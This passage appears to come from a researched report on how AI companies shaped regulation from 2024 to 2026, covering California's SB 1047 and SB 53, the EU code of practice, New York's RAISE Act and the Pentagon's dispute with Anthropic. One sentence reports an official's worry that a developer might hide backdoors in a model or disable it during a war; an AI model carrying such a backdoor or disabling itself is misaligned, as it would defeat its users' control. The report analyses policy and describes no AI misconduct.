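| No Frontier Model Division, the proposed new regulator | No division, but a smaller board to update some of the definitions and issue guidance |
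| No duty on operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers are | Duty kept |

This is the clearest case in these two years of a company's lobbying changing a bill. An amendment followed Anthropic's letter by a few weeks, and a legislator confirmed the link. It's much less clear that the change hurt the public. Anthropic's argument about immature standards is reasonable, and officials with little expertise could easily have done the job badly. But liability works badly for the disasters the bill was about. A company with $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so the fear of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Officials' ability to act early is most valuable when nobody could pay for the harm afterwards.

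The industry remained divided after the changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including some whose employers opposed it.

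The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit meant to protect small developers. Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill didn't take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

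The veto pleased OpenAI, Google and Meta, but that isn't evidence that they caused it. Newsom had also heard from venture capitalists, academics and several Democratic members of Congress who disliked the bill, and he may have agreed with them.

### What seventeen policy experts said about influence

Letters and amendments show only the influence that was put in writing. To find other influence, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry shapes US rules. They counted how many interviewees mentioned each channel of influence.

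| Channel | In practice | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | officials deferring to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
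| Media capture | shaping what the press reports | 7 |

Companies' influence began with agenda-setting, and the 2023 hearing offers a fair example. When Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman gave self-replication as an example of a dangerous ability in a model and promised to send the senator's office a longer list. Self-replication appeared among the White House commitments two months later. Altman may have had nothing to do with that, because many researchers outside the companies also worried about it. But time spent on self-replicating AI leaves senators less time for discrimination or copyright, and lobbying records don't capture this kind of influence.

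The experts mostly worried that industry would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. Ng and LeCun had warned of rules too strict for small rivals. By the end of 2024 both the licensing proposal and SB 1047 had failed, so American policy had moved in the direction the experts feared.

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common or effective any of this is. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and one more interview could have tied information management with academic capture. Counting mentions also measures what comes to mind, so interviewees might mention a channel less often if it works without being noticed. Half of the interviewees named information management, yet Tran and colleagues found little sign in public comments that companies were swamping officials with evidence. Both findings could be correct if companies persuade officials in meetings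 instead. To check, a researcher would need the calendars and emails of the officials involved, as Perrigo had for some of OpenAI's dealings in Brussels.

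## 2025: rules drafted with the developers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The EU's AI Act required the developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It left the details, such as how much testing was enough and who should do it, to a code of practice, which a new AI Office inside the European Commission was supposed to have ready by May 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Other companies have to show this some other way. In practice, most developers would work from the code rather than the Act itself, and they had a good deal of say in what went into it.

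### Who wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts, all named in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), drafted the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. The AI Office chose the thirteen partly because they lacked financial interests, according to the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

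Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs then published a draft, took comments in writing and in online meetings, and revised it. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The companies that build the models, which the Act calls *providers*, could also meet the chairs in workshops closed to everyone else, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first took place on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft came out. The Commission's *First workshop general purpose AI model providers code practice drafting process* justifies this access on the grounds that the code is mainly addressed to providers, so they should be able to discuss it directly with the people writing it.

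### The complaint about access

In April 2025 two campaign groups that investigate corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting, based on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that fifteen American companies, nearly half of those on the list, received invitations to the provider workshops. Everyone else could attend only working group meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. They could submit questions beforehand, vote for other people's and react with emojis. The organisers held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, they warned that only minor changes were still possible.

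Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but the developers had workshops with the chairs, which gave them more influence than a place in an audience of hundreds.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for providers only. The Commission's earlier defence was better, because finding out whether a company can finish a certain test in two weeks requires asking someone who has run it.

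That justifies holding the workshops, but not keeping their contents from the other participants. The Commission had promised transparency about these discussions, yet Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received the minutes. Without minutes, if a company told the chairs that a test was impossible, an academic who had already done it would have had no chance to object.

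The groups also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One was Wavestone, which won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in the same consortium, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised some written comments, which would have given them a chance to decide what the chairs noticed. Nobody has shown that they slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a public management professor the groups consulted, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. In June the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

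Near the end of the drafting, Paul Nemitz, a recently retired Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, a think tank researcher, wrote that a few leading American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text (Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). Their opinion piece gives no documents to support this, but the charge is more serious than the one about the workshops, because the Commission had at least announced those.

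### How three safety rules changed

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes notes from the chairs that explain many of the changes and identify which ones responded to objections from providers. Most disputes over regulatory capture lack such a record. The table follows three rules from the first draft to the final code of 10 July 2025.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
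|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Independent experts must do "sufficient" testing | Needed only if the company can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to test it | Needed unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the company searches for a qualified tester and finds none |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the company decides to release | By the day of release | By the day of release, with a short extension in some cases |
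| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that every company must assess | Still on the list | Off the list |

Providers had told the chairs that outside testing before release could turn into a system of government approval. Other participants wanted the testing to be mandatory. The chairs narrowed the requirement and pointed out that a company was free to disagree with the testers' recommendations.

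The change to the safety report had the same cause and probably matters more. If a report showed that a model could help an amateur attack a power station, the AI Office would have read it before release under the first draft and could have contacted the developer. Under the later versions, the Office may not find out until the day the model is released.

The notes aren't always reliable. The chairs wrote that companies could now remove sensitive commercial information from the reports because providers found publishing them too burdensome, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The real concession was letting companies publish a model card, the summary that most of them already release with a new model, in place of a fuller report.

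In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs made discrimination an optional risk for developers to consider. An example of this risk is a model that marks down job applicants of one ethnic group across thousands of employers. Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change in identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, and it fits the idea that their lobbying worked. But there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a crude hiring program from ten years ago can discriminate. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing whether the chairs found the legal argument persuasive on its own.

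The same draft removed the code's *key performance indicators*, the concrete measures of whether a company had kept a commitment (LexisNexis (2025)). One indicator in the second draft was that outside researchers should get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, had argued that such indicators create perverse incentives and distract companies from real safety work. They can, but it is much easier to show that a company missed a 30-day deadline than that it failed to be helpful. The CAIDP, a digital rights group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

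The industry also lost some arguments. Another paper from the same register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to make outside testing entirely optional and to remove harmful manipulation from the list of mandatory risks. The final code made neither change. Its rule on outside testing is arguably stricter than the second draft's, because it requires companies to bring in testers unless an exception applies. Companies had said they disliked this rule most, so its survival suggests they did not completely capture the process.

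Some of their complaints about the burden also look exaggerated. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, concluded that big companies could mostly manage even the most demanding requirements in the second draft, which came before most of the cuts (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### Why the Commission needed signatures

Governments usually bargain over voluntary agreements by threatening to pass a law. The Commission should have been in a strong position because the Act was already law, and companies that sell to Europeans have to obey it whether or not they sign the code.

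However, the Commission wanted the code to look like a success, which it wouldn't if no company signed. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies used this as leverage. They point out that the Commission could have made the code, or even a stricter version, generally valid without any company's signature. When the final text came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, invited companies to sign because the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, still called it a disproportionate burden, as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reported.

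The code's first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Meta had announced in February that it wouldn't sign, five months before the text was final. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

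Observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began.

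By September 2026 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Some small firms had dropped off the original list, but all the large developers remained. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the code consistently. Discussions of this kind will settle much of what terms like "qualified" and "similarly safe" mean, and the researchers and campaigners who commented on the drafts aren't signatories.

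### The committee that writes the technical standards

The code covers general-purpose models. For high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the Act relies on technical standards, which companies are even more closely involved in writing.

The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies, for a standard on a topic such as human oversight. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. The national bodies comment and vote on it, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, any company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*. Officials must assume the company obeys the parts of the Act the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

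The committee doesn't pay the experts who do the drafting, so most of them need an employer willing to give them the time. A large technology company can spare several people for years, but a charity that works on discrimination often can't spare anyone. In January 2025 the campaign group behind the report on the code published a study of the committee, *Bias Baked In*, which found that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies.

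A head count is a fairly crude measure of influence. It counts a consultant who advises governments as a corporate representative, and it gives the same weight to someone who wrote a clause as to someone who never attended. It also leaves out the national votes, which could reject a text the drafters liked. Still, the study points to an important difference from the code. Companies had privileged access to the experts who wrote the code, but in JTC 21 a company's employee can help write the text.

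The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The delay could have suited the companies even if nobody intended it. Committee members have little reason to hurry when a law can't take effect until they finish, if their employers would rather wait.

### California's SB 53

In June 2025, the experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had consulted after vetoing SB 1047 recommended a focus on transparency. Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, based a new one, SB 53, on that recommendation. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

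The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it will recognise and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved.

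Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They can't punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The most important provision cut during the negotiations would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. It was in a version from the summer of 2025, but Wiener removed it shortly before the final votes. Technology companies had long fought such requirements and may well have pressed for the cut, though Wiener may simply have been trying to avoid a second veto. No public letter ties the cut to a particular company, as Anthropic's letter did for SB 1047.

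OpenAI made its main request in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, asking him to have California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law doesn't go that far, although it lets the state accept a suitable federal system in place of its own incident reports. Had California adopted the proposal, every concession that companies won from the chairs in Brussels would have applied in California too.

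### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, it required a published safety policy, as SB 53 did. Unlike SB 53, it also banned releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have found a company's safety policy too weak even if the company had fully complied with it.

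Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with the sponsors before she signed the bill in December 2025.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Time limit for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
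| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| New office to oversee developers | No | Yes, in the state's financial regulator | No |

Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. Industry groups had campaigned against the bill, and they got the ban removed and the fine cut by nine-tenths. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the version she signed. The sponsors got the new office, which could matter more than the larger fines if it hires people who understand the models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

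### A law that the company writes

California and New York both ended up requiring companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, but each company decides what its policy says and can change it later.

In the 1980s John Braithwaite, Ian Ayres's co-author, proposed a similar system, which he called *enforced self-regulation*. Each firm would write its own rules, because it knows its own business best. A regulator would then approve the rules or send them back, and would punish the firm for breaking them. California has developers write their own rules and penalizes them for breaking them, but no official has to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough to approve.

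There are decent reasons for this. One is Anthropic's objection to SB 1047, that nobody could yet say what a good safety plan looked like. Journalists and rival researchers can also check a published policy, and the law at least requires companies that would rather have no policy to write one.

The drawback is that the law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. One company might promise not to release a model until experts have failed to jailbreak it for 100 hours, then release one that lasted 90. Another might promise to "consider the results of testing" and release a model that experts jailbroke in ten minutes. Only the first would have broken the law, and a sensible lawyer at either company would recommend vaguer wording next time.

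### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known document of this type. Its central promise, when first published in 2023, was that the company would pause if a model became too dangerous for Anthropic's safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, added roadmaps for future safety work and regular risk reports but dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

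The case for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on, and might leave the most careful developer behind. This argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The difference by the time of the change was that keeping the promise might soon be expensive.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have broken SB 53. If the policy counts as the company's framework under the law, Anthropic had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it did publish both. If the policy doesn't count, this requirement did not apply. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The industry's best-known safety promise may therefore never have been in the document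 that California can enforce.

Some other cases show where the law would apply.

| What a large developer does | Would SB 53 catch it? |
|---|---|
| Releases a model without a safeguard that its current framework promises | Yes |
| Weakens its framework and publishes the new version with reasons | No |
| Weakens its framework and never tells anyone | Yes, after 30 days |
| Weakens its framework on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the change three weeks later | Probably not, unless it misled the public in the meantime |
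| Breaks a promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy | Only if it made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |

Even where the answer is yes, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a smaller percentage for any larger one. A company that expects to earn $50 million from releasing a model a month early could pay the fine and keep most of that money.

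The EU's code is somewhat stronger here. It also lets a company write its own framework and decide which risks are acceptable, but the company has to send its updates to the AI Office. The duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act, so it stays the same when the framework changes. The AI Office can tell a company that its new policy isn't good enough, but it's unclear whether it will do so to a company whose signature it worked hard to get.

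### "A sophisticated regulatory capture strategy"

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on social media on 14 October 2025 that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

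Clark said that he found the attack perplexing and that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a longer reply. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that many start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense for Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, an investor who sits on Microsoft's board, also defended Anthropic. Neither they nor Sacks, a professional start-up investor, are neutral observers.

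Amodei is mostly right about SB 53. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model has no duties under the law. One that trains its own frontier model has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but this isn't much next to the cost of training such a model. Sacks was complaining about state laws in general, though, and there were many other bills. To support his claim he would need to name the bills that hurt start-ups and show that Anthropic had pushed for them.

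The public record also makes it hard to believe that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for SB 53. Newsom's experts had recommended transparency rules in June, and Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, less than a week before the legislature passed it. But the company could have been shaping the bill privately for months before the endorsement. Wiener's calendar and the comments he received on each draft would settle the question.

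The charge that Anthropic used SB 53 against its large competitors is more plausible, but the law gave it little advantage over them. SB 53 requires roughly what Anthropic was already doing, so compliance costs the company almost nothing. A rival with no safety policy would have had to develop one from scratch, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety policies of some kind before Newsom signed the law.

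The audits missing from the law would be a better test. Sacks could accuse Anthropic of burdening its rivals if it asked Wiener to keep them, and campaigners could accuse it of weakening the law if it asked him to drop them. A critic therefore has to argue first whether the public would be better off with audits. The useful evidence would then be what Anthropic asked for when it expected its requests to stay private, and whether its staff had calculated what an audit would cost its competitors.

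## January to early June 2026: from the Pentagon's ultimatum to the executive order on pre-release testing

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration wanted AI companies to drop restrictions, and was pressing Anthropic to drop two in particular. Five months later President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share their most capable models with the government before anyone else outside the company could use them. Anthropic was central to both episodes. Officials first tried to punish it as a supplier, and later were eager to use one of its models.

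### Two restrictions on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were fairly permissive. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

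That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses therefore didn't resolve his concern about surveillance. An agency can legally buy a good deal of data about Americans, and an AI might combine millions of those records into a file on every citizen without clearly breaking any law.

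The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military carries out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and stresses the uncertainty for commanders who depend on such a supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. An officer responding to an incoming missile would reasonably object to making that call. But Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off, so it could enforce its usage terms only through the contract.

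On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the whole government and from anyone affiliated with his department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have hurt Anthropic more than losing the contract.

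Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Anthropic later presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the bargaining model from environmental policy, a firm gives in when the threatened penalty would harm it more than accepting the terms. Anthropic's refusal suggests that it expected the courts to block the penalty, or that it valued the two restrictions very highly. It may have valued them partly because they helped its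 reputation with staff and customers.

### What the threats could legally achieve

The government can always stop buying Claude. Nobody in the dispute seriously denied this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the president make a company accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other customers, and wilful refusal is a crime. The Act clearly covers an order for more of the tyres a factory already makes. It is much less clear that the president can demand a product without the seller's usual terms, or make a company retrain a model to do something it now refuses. The regulations under the Act generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied Claude without the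 two restrictions, and the government could have replied that it wanted the same model and was changing only the contract. Hegseth never used the Act, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

He did use two separate supply-chain laws, both on 3 March. Their definitions are similar, but the differences decided the lawsuits.

| | Provision from 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
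|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the government need to show a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

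The 2010 provision allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier out of sensitive computer systems used for national security. It doesn't apply to other agencies or allow the secretary to make contractors cut all ties with the supplier. Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that sews army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements, although neither the boots nor the advertisements involve a national security system.

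The 2018 Act can bar contractors from using Claude on federal contracts, but the limits of that ban are also unclear. A law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, raises the question of whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a contract only indirectly. The analysis predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

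### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over the 2010 provision and in Washington over the 2018 Act. The California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) reported that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully.

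In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war or hide backdoors in it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered. Lin also found the memo hard to reconcile with an email that Michael sent Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

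The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the 2018 Act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously", should mean something hostile or deceptive. Her reading seems more natural, because every developer trains its models to refuse some things. The National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, any supplier that can push a software update is a potential risk.

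The party of the president who appointed each judge doesn't fully explain the split. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

The courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits on AI. Michael's memo offers some support for each finding. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, which sounds like a contract dispute, and increased again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The reference to the press makes it hard to believe that speech played no part. But Hegseth's deadline was about the contract, and he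 might well have treated a company that had kept quiet the same way.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the panel, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its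 contractors' defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Persuasion and coercion

American officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like and urge it to change, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to suppress speech, even without a formal order. The Supreme Court made this distinction in two cases that did not involve AI.

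In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that it had set up an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

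In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had told executives at Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, because an official can't use her power over one company to punish another organisation's speech. In such cases, judges look at the official's tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

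Hegseth's ultimatum was clearly coercive by those tests. But governments often coerce companies lawfully, for instance with tax bills, so the dispute is about whether he was punishing speech or bargaining over a contract. His order to contractors looks more like Vullo's alleged conduct, since it used the Pentagon's power over thousands of other businesses to isolate one critic. Fear of such tactics led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and three other groups to file the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic.

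These cases would help a developer less if officials pressed it to submit a model for safety tests, because a request to measure whether a model can hack into a power station isn't obviously an attack on anyone's speech. The developer's better defence would be that no statute requires the test.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so it would give access only to selected organisations. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase were among the first members of this trusted-access programme, Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

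A model like this can also combine weaknesses. One flaw might let an attacker read a file and another might let them log in with a password from that file, though neither flaw would be of much use alone.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting Mythos as alarmingly capable, so the most persuasive support for its warnings came from David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering six months earlier. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told his podcast audience to take the cyber risk seriously and called it "more on the real side". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, called Mythos a "step up" on earlier models. But it didn't find a dramatic lead in every test, and the security firm AISLE found that open-source models could detect many of the weaknesses Anthropic had publicised, according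 to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. These findings make Mythos look less exceptional, but they don't ease concerns about software security.

Officials wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was already using the model. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Anthropic ban and had invited companies to "table reads" of it. One source called this a way to "save face and bring em back in."

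By then OpenAI and Google had signed agreements allowing use for "all lawful purposes" in classified work, though both claimed that their deals kept to the two limits Anthropic had sought. If so, the Pentagon gave the two companies something close to what it had refused Anthropic. Amodei didn't believe the claim and told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

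Mythos probably sped up the policy change rather than starting it. One source told Axios that officials had begun work on a security framework before the announcement. Sacks, a leading opponent of AI regulation, had also left his White House role in March.

### Who helped with the order

In May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, so five large developers had now agreed to such testing.

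The White House was meanwhile considering a more ambitious plan, which Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described as Pentagon-led tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held one meeting with technology and cyber companies and another with their trade groups. Officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time, says it worked with officials for ten weeks as the approach took shape.

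Axios' account mentions companies and trade groups but no public-interest organisation, the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to include in negotiations. A consumer group or an independent security researcher might have asked who would check the government's tests.

Trump planned to sign the order in May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed on 2 June.

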